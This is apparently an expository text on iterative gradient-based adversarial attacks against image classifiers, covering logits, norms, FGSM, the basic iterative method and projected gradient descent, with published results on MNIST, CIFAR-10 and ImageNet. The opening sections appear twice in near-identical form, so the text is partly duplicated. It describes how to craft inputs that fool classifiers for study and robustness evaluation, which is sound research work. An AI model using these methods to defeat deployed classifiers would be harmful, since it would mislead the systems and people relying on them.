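# Iterative gradient-based adversarial attacks: formal definitions and measures of success

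## Classifiers, input gradients and adversarial examples

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a procedure that changes an input, usually very slightly, until the classifier gives it the wrong label. In most research, the classifier is a neural network that labels images. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) shows pairs of photographs that look alike to a person, but the network AlexNet labels the first of each pair correctly and the second as an ostrich.

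Gradient-based attacks find adversarial changes to an image by computing how fast the classifier's error changes with each pixel value, then shifting the pixels in the direction that increases the error. An iterative attack repeats both steps several times.

### The classifier and its scores

An input x is a list of d numbers, each between 0 and 1, so x lies in the box [0,1]^d. A greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072.

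A classifier with C classes is a function f that sends every such x to one label in {1, ..., C}. A neural network gets to the label by way of C real-valued scores z_1(x), ..., z_C(x), the logits. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit:

f(x) = argmax over c of z_c(x).

The true label y is the class to which x really belongs, as the dataset records it. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people usually read as probabilities:

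p_c(x) = exp(z_c(x)) / (exp(z_1(x)) + ... + exp(z_C(x))).

Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. For attacks the more useful quantity is often the margin, the true class's logit minus the highest of the others:

m(x, y) = z_y(x) − max over c ≠ y of z_c(x).

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives the logits 2, 1 and −1. The softmax probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If the first class is the true one, the margin is 1 and the prediction is right. If the second class is the true one, the margin is −1 and the prediction is wrong. The margin also equals the logarithm of the ratio of the true class's probability to the highest probability among the other classes, so it keeps growing even when the true class's probability is already close to 1.

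### The input gradient

A loss L(x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on x. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of p_y(x). The loss depends on both the input and the network's parameters θ, which are the weights learned during training.

Training lowers the loss by changing θ, whereas an attack holds θ fixed and raises the loss by changing the image. The input gradient ∇ₓL(x, y) is the vector of d partial derivatives of the loss with respect to the coordinates of x, with θ fixed. Its i-th entry is the rate at which the loss changes as the i-th pixel value increases.

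Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, can also compute the input gradient. It applies the chain rule backwards from the output layer, computing the derivatives for each layer's weights along the way. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) shows this chain ending one step beyond the first layer, with the derivative with respect to the input x. This last derivative is the only one an attack needs, and training does not use it.

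*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, presented in 2013 and put online in 2017) derives the gradient of the classifier's score for several kinds of model. For a linear score w·x + b, the gradient is w at every input. For a network with one hidden layer and an output g between 0 and 1, the gradient varies with x and contains the factor g(1 − g), which is close to zero when the network is nearly certain. An attacker who follows the gradient of the output itself may therefore find that it is almost zero on the inputs the model classifies most confidently. Avoiding this problem depends a lot on the choice of loss.

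Computing an input gradient exactly requires access to the model's internals. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) defines white-box access as knowledge of the architecture, the parameters, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the workings of any defence. Serban and colleagues add the training data, though the gradient calculation doesn't require it. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Biggio and colleagues describe how such an attacker can still use gradients, by training a substitute classifier on similar data, attacking the substitute, and trying the resulting inputs on the real target.

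### The size of a perturbation

The perturbation δ = x′ − x is the difference between the changed input x′ and the original x. Its size depends on the norm. For p ≥ 1,

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ_1|^p + ... + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows without limit the value approaches the largest single change, which is the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ0 "norm" falls outside the formula and counts the coordinates that differ from zero. (Strictly it is no norm at all, since doubling δ leaves it unchanged.)

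Take δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0). Then

- ‖δ‖₀ = 2
- ‖δ‖₁ = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7
- ‖δ‖₂ = √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5
- ‖δ‖∞ = 0.4

The vector (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) has the same ℓ2 norm, 0.5. Its ℓ∞ norm is smaller, at 0.25, while its ℓ1 norm is 1 and its ℓ0 count is 4. Which of the two perturbations is smaller therefore depends on the norm. The largest ℓ2 norm that an ℓ∞ limit allows also grows with dimension. On an MNIST digit, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.25 lets all 784 pixels change by 0.25 at once, which gives an ℓ2 norm of 7.

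The ℓ0 count has variants. Serban and colleagues count pixels, and a colour pixel counts once if any of its three values changes, so their figure can be as low as a third of the number of changed coordinates. None of these measures tracks human perception exactly. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) acknowledges this but still uses ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, because most earlier work used one of them.

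### What counts as an adversarial example

Let x be an input that the classifier labels correctly, so f(x) = y. An adversarial example for x is a misclassified input x′ = x + δ that lies in [0,1]^d and is close to x in the chosen norm. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class counts as success, so the condition is f(x′) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong class y′ beforehand, and the condition is f(x′) = y′. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first decade, calls these attacks "error-generic" and "error-specific", respectively.

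Authors differ over what else belongs in the definition. Szegedy and colleagues pose the targeted problem of finding the closest image to x that the classifier labels y′. Serban and colleagues also require the smallest possible perturbation, along with a correctly classified original, but acknowledge that the perturbation isn't always the smallest possible. Dong and colleagues require only that the label of x′ differ from y. These differences change which inputs count as successes for an attack.

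All the definitions depend on the assumption that y is still the correct label for x′. This is safe enough for tiny perturbations, but it depends on the perturbation limit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, allow each MNIST pixel to change by 0.25 and note that people still read the digits without difficulty. At a limit of 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could be expected to classify the images correctly.

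Whether a perturbation δ fools a classifier depends on its direction as well as its size. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units and found perturbations that fooled it on every training image, with an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel (the root mean square, which is the ℓ2 norm divided by 28). Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on the same network. An attack can use the input gradient to choose the direction of δ.

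### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest gradient-based attack takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it, and its derivation begins with a linear approximation of the loss around x. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, a software library of attacks, treat this approximation as the basis of gradient-based attacks in general:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ, where g = ∇ₓL(x, y).

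Suppose the attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε, that is, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker wants to make g·δ = g_1δ_1 + ... + g_dδ_d as large as possible. The coordinates don't interact in this sum, and each one can be settled separately. Where g_i is positive the best choice is δ_i = ε, and where g_i is negative it is δ_i = −ε. The whole perturbation is then ε times the sign of the gradient, and the approximation predicts a rise in the loss of ε‖g‖₁. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

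x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Any coordinate that lands outside [0,1] goes back to the nearest end of the interval. A targeted version takes the gradient of L(x, y′) and subtracts its sign, which lowers the loss for the class that the attacker wants. (The original paper speaks of linearising around the current value of θ. The derivation only works if one reads x there.)

The sign function comes only from the ℓ∞ limit. Under an ℓ2 limit, the same argument gives δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, a step in the direction of the gradient. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

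Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear score w·x to explain why such a small change has such a large effect. If w has n entries of average magnitude m, adding the perturbation ε · sign(w) to x raises the score by εmn. (Their text omits the ε in the perturbation; *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) restores it.) With m = 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the score rises by 9.8 on an MNIST digit and by 38.4 on a CIFAR-10 image, although no pixel value changes by more than 0.25 in either.

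FGSM is exact for logistic regression, apart from the limits of the pixel range. The loss of this two-class model depends on x only through the linear score w·x + b, so the perturbation that moves the score furthest in the wrong direction also raises the loss the most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to distinguish threes from sevens, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% on clean digits to 99%. On all ten digits, at the same ε, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed images, and a maxout network, which is deeper and less linear, misclassified 89.4%.

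The maxout network still classified about a tenth of the digits correctly. There may be no adversarial example within 0.25 of these digits, or there may be one that the single step went past.

### When one step is not enough

The linear approximation is only reliable near x, but FGSM takes a single step of the largest size ε allows. Suppose that the loss changes by s − 2s² after a distance s along the chosen direction. The slope at the start is 1, so under the linear approximation a step of 0.5 would raise the loss by 0.5. The loss actually peaks at s = 0.25, where it has risen by 0.125, and returns to its starting value at s = 0.5. An attacker who stopped at 0.25 and recomputed the gradient would have found a slope of zero and known not to go further in that direction.

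Real networks bend like this to some degree. Many consist of rectified linear units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and the logits are exactly linear inside each region and change slope at the borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an input and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions, and that the FGSM direction runs through significantly more non-linearity than a random direction. The paper concludes that this refutes Goodfellow's linear explanation. That seems too strong to me as a general conclusion, since a line can cross many borders while the slope barely changes at any of them.

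## Classifiers, input gradients and adversarial examples

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a procedure that changes an input, usually very slightly, until the classifier gives it the wrong label. In most of the research, the classifier is a neural network that labels images. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) shows pairs of photographs that look alike to a person, but the network AlexNet labels the first of each pair correctly and the second as an ostrich.

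Gradient-based attacks find such changes by computing how fast the classifier's error changes with each pixel value, then shifting the pixels in the direction that increases the error. An iterative attack takes several of these steps and recomputes the rates before each one.

### The classifier and its scores

Let an input x be a list of d numbers, each between 0 and 1, so x lies in the box [0,1]^d. A greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072.

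A classifier with C classes is a function f that sends every such x to one label in {1, ..., C}. A neural network gets to the label by way of C real-valued scores z_1(x), ..., z_C(x), the logits. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit:

f(x) = argmax over c of z_c(x).

The true label y is the class to which x really belongs, as the dataset records it. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people usually read as probabilities:

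p_c(x) = exp(z_c(x)) / (exp(z_1(x)) + ... + exp(z_C(x))).

Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. For attacks the more useful quantity is often the margin, the true class's logit minus the highest of the others:

m(x, y) = z_y(x) − max over c ≠ y of z_c(x).

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives the logits 2, 1 and −1. The softmax probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, so the classifier predicts the first class. This prediction is correct with a margin of 1 if the first class is the true one, and wrong with a margin of −1 if the second is. The margin also equals the logarithm of the ratio of the true class's probability to the highest probability among the other classes, so it can keep growing when the true class's probability is already close to 1.

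### The input gradient

A loss L(x, y) is a number that is small when the classifier does well on x and large when it does badly. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of p_y(x). The loss depends on both the input and the network's parameters θ, the weights learned in training.

Training adjusts θ to lower the loss on fixed images, while an attack keeps θ fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The input gradient ∇ₓL(x, y) is the vector of the d partial derivatives of the loss with respect to the coordinates of x. Its i-th entry is the rate at which the loss changes as the i-th pixel value increases.

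Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, can also compute the input gradient. It applies the chain rule backwards from the output layer, computing the derivatives for each layer's weights along the way. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) shows this chain extended one step past the first layer, to the derivative with respect to the input x. Attacks use this last derivative, which training does not need.

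*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, from a 2013 conference, put online in 2017) derives the gradient of the classifier's score for several kinds of model. For a linear score w·x + b, the gradient is w at every input. For a network with one hidden layer and an output g between 0 and 1, the gradient varies with x and contains the factor g(1 − g). This factor is close to zero whenever the network is close to certain, so the gradient of the output may be too small for an attacker to follow on the inputs that the model classifies most confidently. Whether an attack avoids this problem depends a lot on the choice of loss.

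Computing an input gradient exactly requires access to the model's internals. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, define white-box access as knowledge of the architecture, the parameters, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the workings of any defence. Serban and colleagues add the training data, though the gradient calculation doesn't require it. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. A gradient attack is still possible using a method Biggio and colleagues describe, in which the attacker trains a substitute classifier on similar data, attacks the substitute, and tries the result on the real target.

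### The size of a perturbation

The perturbation δ = x′ − x is the difference between the changed input x′ and the original x. Its size depends on the norm. For p ≥ 1,

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ_1|^p + ... + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows without limit the value approaches the largest single change, which is the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ0 "norm" falls outside the formula and counts the coordinates that differ from zero. (Strictly it is no norm at all, since doubling δ leaves it unchanged.)

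Take δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0). Then

- ‖δ‖₀ = 2
- ‖δ‖₁ = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7
- ‖δ‖₂ = √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5
- ‖δ‖∞ = 0.4

The vector (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) has the same ℓ2 norm, 0.5. Its ℓ∞ norm is smaller, at 0.25, while its ℓ1 norm is 1 and its ℓ0 count is 4. Which of the two perturbations is smaller therefore depends on the norm. The ℓ2 norm allowed by a given ℓ∞ limit also grows with dimension. On an MNIST digit, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.25 lets all 784 pixels change by 0.25, which gives an ℓ2 norm of 7.

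The ℓ0 count has variants. Serban and colleagues count a colour pixel once if any of its three values changes, so their figure can be as low as a third of the number of changed coordinates. None of these measures matches human perception exactly. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) acknowledges this but uses ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ because most earlier work had used one of them.

### What counts as an adversarial example

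Let x be an input that the classifier gets right, so f(x) = y. An adversarial example for x is an input x′ = x + δ that the classifier gets wrong, where x′ is inside [0,1]^d and close to x in the chosen norm. An untargeted attack requires only that f(x′) ≠ y, while a targeted attack requires f(x′) = y′ for a wrong class y′ chosen beforehand. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first decade, calls untargeted attacks "error-generic" and targeted attacks "error-specific".

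Authors differ over what else belongs in the definition. Szegedy and colleagues define a targeted problem, which is to find the closest image to x that the classifier labels y′. Serban and colleagues require a correctly classified original and the smallest possible perturbation, though they acknowledge that the perturbation need not always be the smallest. Dong and colleagues require only that the label of x′ differ from y. These differences affect which inputs count as successful attacks.

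All the definitions assume that y is still the correct label for x′, but whether it is depends on the perturbation limit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, allow each MNIST pixel to change by up to 0.25 and note that people still read the digits without difficulty. At a limit of 0.5, an attacker could turn every image the same flat grey, making the digits indistinguishable to both people and classifiers.

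Whether a perturbation δ is adversarial depends on its direction as well as its size, and the input gradient supplies a direction. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units and found perturbations that made it misclassify every training image. The average distortion was 0.058 per pixel (the root mean square, which is the ℓ2 norm divided by 28). Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on the same network.

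### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest gradient-based attack takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it, and its derivation begins with a linear approximation of the loss around x. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, the paper behind a software library of attacks, treat this approximation as the basis of gradient-based attacks in general:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ, where g = ∇ₓL(x, y).

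Suppose the attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε, that is, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker wants to make g·δ = g_1δ_1 + ... + g_dδ_d as large as possible. The coordinates don't interact in this sum, so the attacker can settle each one separately. Where g_i is positive the best choice is δ_i = ε, and where g_i is negative it is δ_i = −ε. The whole perturbation is then ε times the sign of the gradient, and the approximation predicts a rise in the loss of ε‖g‖₁. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

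x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Any coordinate that lands outside [0,1] goes back to the nearest end of the interval. A targeted version takes the gradient of L(x, y′) and subtracts its sign, which lowers the loss for the class that the attacker wants. (The original paper speaks of linearising around the current value of θ. The derivation only works if one reads x there.)

The sign function appears because the perturbation is bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. If it is bounded in the ℓ2 norm instead, the same argument gives δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, a step in the direction of the gradient. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

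Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear score w·x to explain why such a small change can have a large effect. If w has n entries of average magnitude m, adding the perturbation ε · sign(w) to x raises the score by εmn. (Their text omits the ε from the perturbation; *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) restores it.) With m = 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the score rises by 9.8 on an MNIST digit and by 38.4 on a CIFAR-10 image, although no pixel value changes by more than 0.25.

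FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a two-class model whose loss depends on x only through w·x + b, because the perturbation that moves this linear score furthest in the wrong direction also raises the loss the most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell threes from sevens, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25. On all ten digits, at the same ε, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed images, and a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%.

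The maxout network still classified about a tenth of the digits correctly after the attack. There may be no adversarial example within 0.25 of these digits, or there may be one that the single step missed.

### When one step is not enough

The linear approximation is only reliable near x, but FGSM takes a single step as large as ε allows. Suppose that moving a distance s in the chosen direction changes the loss by s − 2s². The slope at the start is 1, so under the linear approximation a step of 0.5 would raise the loss by 0.5. The loss actually peaks at s = 0.25, where it has risen by 0.125, and returns to its starting value at s = 0.5. An attacker who stopped at 0.25 and recomputed the gradient would have found a slope of zero and known not to go further.

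Real networks are also nonlinear. Many are built from rectified linear units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions, with logits that are exactly linear inside each region and change slope at the borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an input and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions, and that the FGSM direction passes through significantly more nonlinearity than a random direction does. The paper concludes that this refutes Goodfellow's linear explanation. That conclusion is probably too strong, since a line can cross many borders with little change in slope at each. The finding is still reason enough for an attacker not to trust a gradient far from the point where it was computed.

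Results on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, support the same conclusion. The 2018 survey of attacks in computer vision reports top-1 error rates of around 63–69% under FGSM for ε between 2 and 32, on pixel values from 0 to 255. A larger ε permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a perfect attack would never do worse with a larger ε. Here a sixteenfold increase in ε raised the error rate by a few percentage points at most, which suggests that the single step failed to exploit most of the additional perturbations allowed.

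### From evasion to iterative attacks

Attacks on classifiers are older than the interest in deep networks. Serban and colleagues trace the first publication to 2004, when Dalvi and others fooled linear spam filters by editing the text of emails. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues used gradient descent to evade support vector machines and neural networks, using malicious PDF files as a realistic test. Szegedy and colleagues then found the weakness in deep image classifiers, coined the term "adversarial examples", and searched for small perturbations with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the search to one step with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which was fast enough to use during training. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Kurakin and others with the iterative extension of FGSM in 2016, and *Towards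 Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) identified the multi-step version as projected gradient descent, which pulls the input back within the perturbation limit after each step. In a way, these methods returned to an earlier approach, since the 2013 algorithm of Biggio and colleagues already took repeated gradient steps and pulled the point back when it moved too far, and L-BFGS is also iterative.

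### Notation

Papers do not share a common notation, and some of the conflicts are confusing. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, uses z for the softmax values and f for the logits. It also flips the sign of the loss, so its attacks minimise the loss. The definitions below follow the first column.

| Symbol | Meaning | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| x, x′ | original input, changed input | |
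| y, y′ | true label, target class | target: l in Szegedy and colleagues, y∗ in Dong and colleagues |
| z_c(x), p_c(x) | logit and softmax probability of class c | f_c and z_c in Cinà and colleagues |
| m(x, y) | margin | |
| L(x, y) | loss, which an untargeted attack raises | J in Goodfellow and colleagues |
| ∇ₓL(x, y) | input gradient, with θ fixed | |
| δ | perturbation; δ_i is its i-th coordinate | r in Szegedy and colleagues, η in Goodfellow and colleagues, ρ in Rauber and colleagues |
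| ε | perturbation budget, the largest size allowed | d_max in Biggio and colleagues, whose ε is a stopping tolerance |
| x_0, ..., x_T | attack path, the inputs that an iterative attack visits in order | superscripts in Biggio and colleagues |

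## The update rule of an iterative attack

An iterative attack takes an input x, its label y and a model, and gives back a changed input x′. Cinà and colleagues write every attack in their benchmark as a function of this kind, a(x, y, model). They wrap the model in a counter that records each forward pass (from a point to its logits) and each backward pass (from the loss back to the input gradient). Inside the function, gradient-based attacks repeat one step:

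x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α_t · d(g_t, s_t)), for t = 0, 1, ..., T − 1.

The symbols have these meanings:

- g_t = ∇ₓL(x_t, y) is the input gradient at the current point.
- s_t is the memory, meaning anything the attack carries over from earlier steps, such as a running sum of past gradients. Many attacks have none.
- d(g_t, s_t) is the direction of the step. (The letter d on its own still stands for the number of coordinates.)
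- α_t is the step size, a positive number.
- Π is the projection, which replaces a point by the nearest point of the feasible set, usually the inputs that lie within ε of x and inside [0,1]^d.

FGSM is the case T = 1 with α_0 = ε and d = sign(g_0).

### Where the input, the label and the model enter

The attack starts at or near the original input x, which also determines the feasible set for the projection. After the first step, the attack computes the gradient at x_t rather than at x.

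The label y, or the target y′ in a targeted attack, affects the path only through the loss.

The model affects the path through the gradient. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, spell this out with the chain rule:

∇ₓL = (∂L/∂z_1) ∇ₓz_1 + ... + (∂L/∂z_C) ∇ₓz_C.

The C gradients on the right are the rows of the model's Jacobian, a matrix with C rows and d columns. The loss determines only the weight of each row. If the loss is the negative margin, for instance, the true class's row has weight −1, the row of the highest-scoring other class has +1, and all the others have 0. Backpropagation computes the weighted sum in a single backward pass without building the matrix. A few attacks use the whole Jacobian, so the computation they require grows with the number of classes as well as the number of pixels. Sheatsley and colleagues say most papers overlook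 this.

The stopping test, if there is one, and the choice of which point to return both need the model's output but no gradient. The stopping test checks whether f(x_t) ≠ y, and the choice of point compares predicted labels or loss values along the path. The attack already computes the logits for x_0 to x_{T−1} in the forward pass that precedes each backward pass. It never takes a gradient at x_T, so testing that point requires one more forward pass.

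Sometimes the label also comes from the model's output. CleverHans, a software library of attacks, uses the predicted class when the user supplies no label. This makes no difference when the prediction is correct, but when it is wrong, the attack pushes the input away from the wrong class and may correct the mistake. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, use the output to pick a target. Their "least likely class" method steps towards the class with the lowest probability at x. They chose this because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

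### The generalised algorithm

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, reduce gradient-based attacks to one general algorithm. They write it for a targeted attack that lowers a loss. With the signs turned round for an untargeted attack, it goes:

1. Choose a starting point x_0.
2. Choose the model that supplies the gradients.
3. For t = 0, ..., T − 1:
   - take a gradient step, u = x_t + α_t · d(g_t, s_t)
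   - project, x_{t+1} = Π(u)
4. Return the best point on the attack path.

An iterative attack can start from x, a randomly perturbed copy of x, or a sample from the target class. A sample from the target class is usually far from x, but the model already gives it the target label, so the attack can use its remaining iterations to bring it closer to x.

The attacker normally computes gradients on the target model. If the target is not differentiable, or not smooth enough for its gradients to be informative, the attacker can instead use gradients from a surrogate, a smoother model that approximates the target. The final test must still use the target's own output, because a point that fools the surrogate may not fool the target, even if the optimisation went perfectly.

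**Gradient step.** The basic form uses one gradient per iteration, but the algorithm allows several. This step does not enforce the constraints, so u may lie outside the budget or the valid pixel range.

Each iteration ends with the projection, so x_1, ..., x_T are all feasible whatever step was taken. An attack can therefore use steps whose sizes add up to far more than ε.

**Returned point.** Pintor and colleagues return the point with the best loss value among those that fool the target. Many implementations return x_T, including the CleverHans loop, which has no stopping test other than the step count. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, keep the point with the highest loss, whether or not it fools the target.

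The condition can matter when there are more than two classes. Suppose one point on the path has probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, with the true class first, and another has 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The model classifies the first point correctly, with a cross-entropy of 0.92, and misclassifies the second, with a cross-entropy of 0.80. An attack that selects the point with the highest cross-entropy would return the first, even though only the second is misclassified.

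### Steepest-ascent directions

We still have to choose d. A small move δ changes the loss by about g·δ, where g is the gradient at the current point. The steepest-ascent direction is the δ of size 1 that maximizes g·δ, so it depends on the norm used to measure size.

**ℓ∞.** This is the FGSM derivation with ε = 1, so δ = sign(g) and the value of g·δ is ‖g‖₁.

**ℓ2.** g·δ = ‖g‖₂ ‖δ‖₂ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two vectors. cos φ reaches its maximum of 1 when δ points in the same direction as g, so δ = g/‖g‖₂ and g·δ = ‖g‖₂.

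**ℓ1.** The absolute changes may add up to at most 1, so the attacker has a fixed allowance to divide among the coordinates. A unit spent on coordinate i brings in |g_i|. The whole allowance should therefore go to the coordinate j with the largest |g_j|:

g·δ ≤ |g_1||δ_1| + ... + |g_d||δ_d| ≤ ‖g‖∞ (|δ_1| + ... + |δ_d|) ≤ ‖g‖∞.

Equality holds for δ = sign(g_j) e_j, where e_j has a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. If several coordinates tie for the largest, any division among them does equally well, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out. The same paper covers all norms with one formula. With q = p/(p − 1), it is

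δ_i = sign(g_i) · (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1).

At p = 2 the exponent is 1, which gives the normalised gradient. As p grows without limit, q approaches 1 and the exponent approaches 0, so only the sign of each coordinate remains. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and every coordinate except the largest approaches 0.

For the gradient g = (2, −3, 6) the three directions are:

| Norm | Direction of size 1 | Predicted rise in the loss |
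|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (1, −1, 1) | 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 |
| ℓ2 | (2/7, −3/7, 6/7) | √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7 |
| ℓ1 | (0, 0, 1) | 6 |

A perturbation of size 1 in ℓ∞ can be larger than any of size 1 in ℓ1. The ℓ∞ direction here has an ℓ1 norm of 3, so the figures in the last column do not show that ℓ∞ is the best attack.

The three directions also apply outside iterative attacks. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) lists them as ways to make training examples, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) calls them standard results. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 directions that a step of size ε raises the loss by ε times the value derived above, with an error of order ε², and that no other perturbation of the same size does better by more than order ε². Splitting the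 step into T steps of size ε/T and recomputing the gradient each time reduces the total error to order ε²/T, because each of the T steps has an error of order ε²/T². This argument needs a smooth loss, which networks of rectified linear units don't strictly have.

An update rule that uses the sign of the gradient must define sign(0). *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) sets sign(0) = 0, so a coordinate with zero gradient does not change. If the whole gradient is zero and the attack has no memory, x_t stays the same in every later step.

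The ℓ1 direction is correct but nearly useless for a short attack without modification, because each step changes at most one coordinate. Ten steps change at most ten of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. CleverHans does not allow this step in its projected gradient attack, and users are pointed to a different one. The usual fix is to move the k coordinates with the largest gradients by equal amounts, each according to the sign of its gradient. Croce and Hein trace this fix to an attack named SLIDE.

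Croce and Hein found a partial justification for this repair. The ℓ1 derivation ignores the pixel range, but no pixel can change by more than its distance to 0 or 1. With that limit, the best step changes the coordinate with the largest |g_i| until it reaches the end of its range, then the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. At ε = 12, a common ℓ1 budget for CIFAR-10, this step changes at least 12 coordinates, and Croce and Hein put the expected number for a random image above 2ε, or 24. That is still too few for quick progress, so their attack starts by changing a fifth of all coordinates at once and narrows the selection as it runs.

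### The basic iterative method

Kurakin and colleagues extended FGSM directly by starting at x, taking steps of α · sign(g_t), and clipping after each one so that every pixel stays within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. For pixel values from 0 to 255, they set α = 1, the smallest change an image file can store. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They chose this rule heuristically, so that a pixel could reach the edge of its allowed range with a few steps to spare.

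Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 classifier. Under FGSM, accuracy stayed roughly level up to ε = 32 and then fell almost to zero by ε = 128, but a perturbation that large makes the image unrecognisable to people too. The basic iterative method did better than FGSM for ε below 48 and stopped improving after that, while the least-likely-class version caused most images to be misclassified at fairly small ε. The researchers say the results differ because FGSM adds full-strength noise to every pixel, whereas the iterative methods find finer perturbations.

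Fine perturbations hold up less well outside the computer. In the same work, Kurakin and colleagues printed the images and photographed them. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that the FGSM images survived this best and the least-likely-class images worst.

### Projected gradient descent

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* uses the same signed step and the same projection, but starts from a uniformly random point within ε of x. In CleverHans one piece of code covers both methods, with a switch for the random start. The word "descent" comes from optimisation, where the convention is to minimise. Raising L is the same as descending on −L. (The paper's formula, as printed, evaluates the gradient at x in every step. Read literally, this would repeat the first direction forever, so it has to mean x_t.)

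The paper runs 40 steps of size 0.01 at ε = 0.3 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values up to 255, it trains with 7 steps of size 2 at ε = 8 and uses 20 such steps for its hardest test. The CIFAR-10 network, trained throughout on attacked images, correctly classified 56.1% of test images under FGSM, 50.0% under the 7-step attack and 45.8% under the 20-step attack. FGSM alone would therefore have overstated this network's accuracy under attack by at least ten percentage points.

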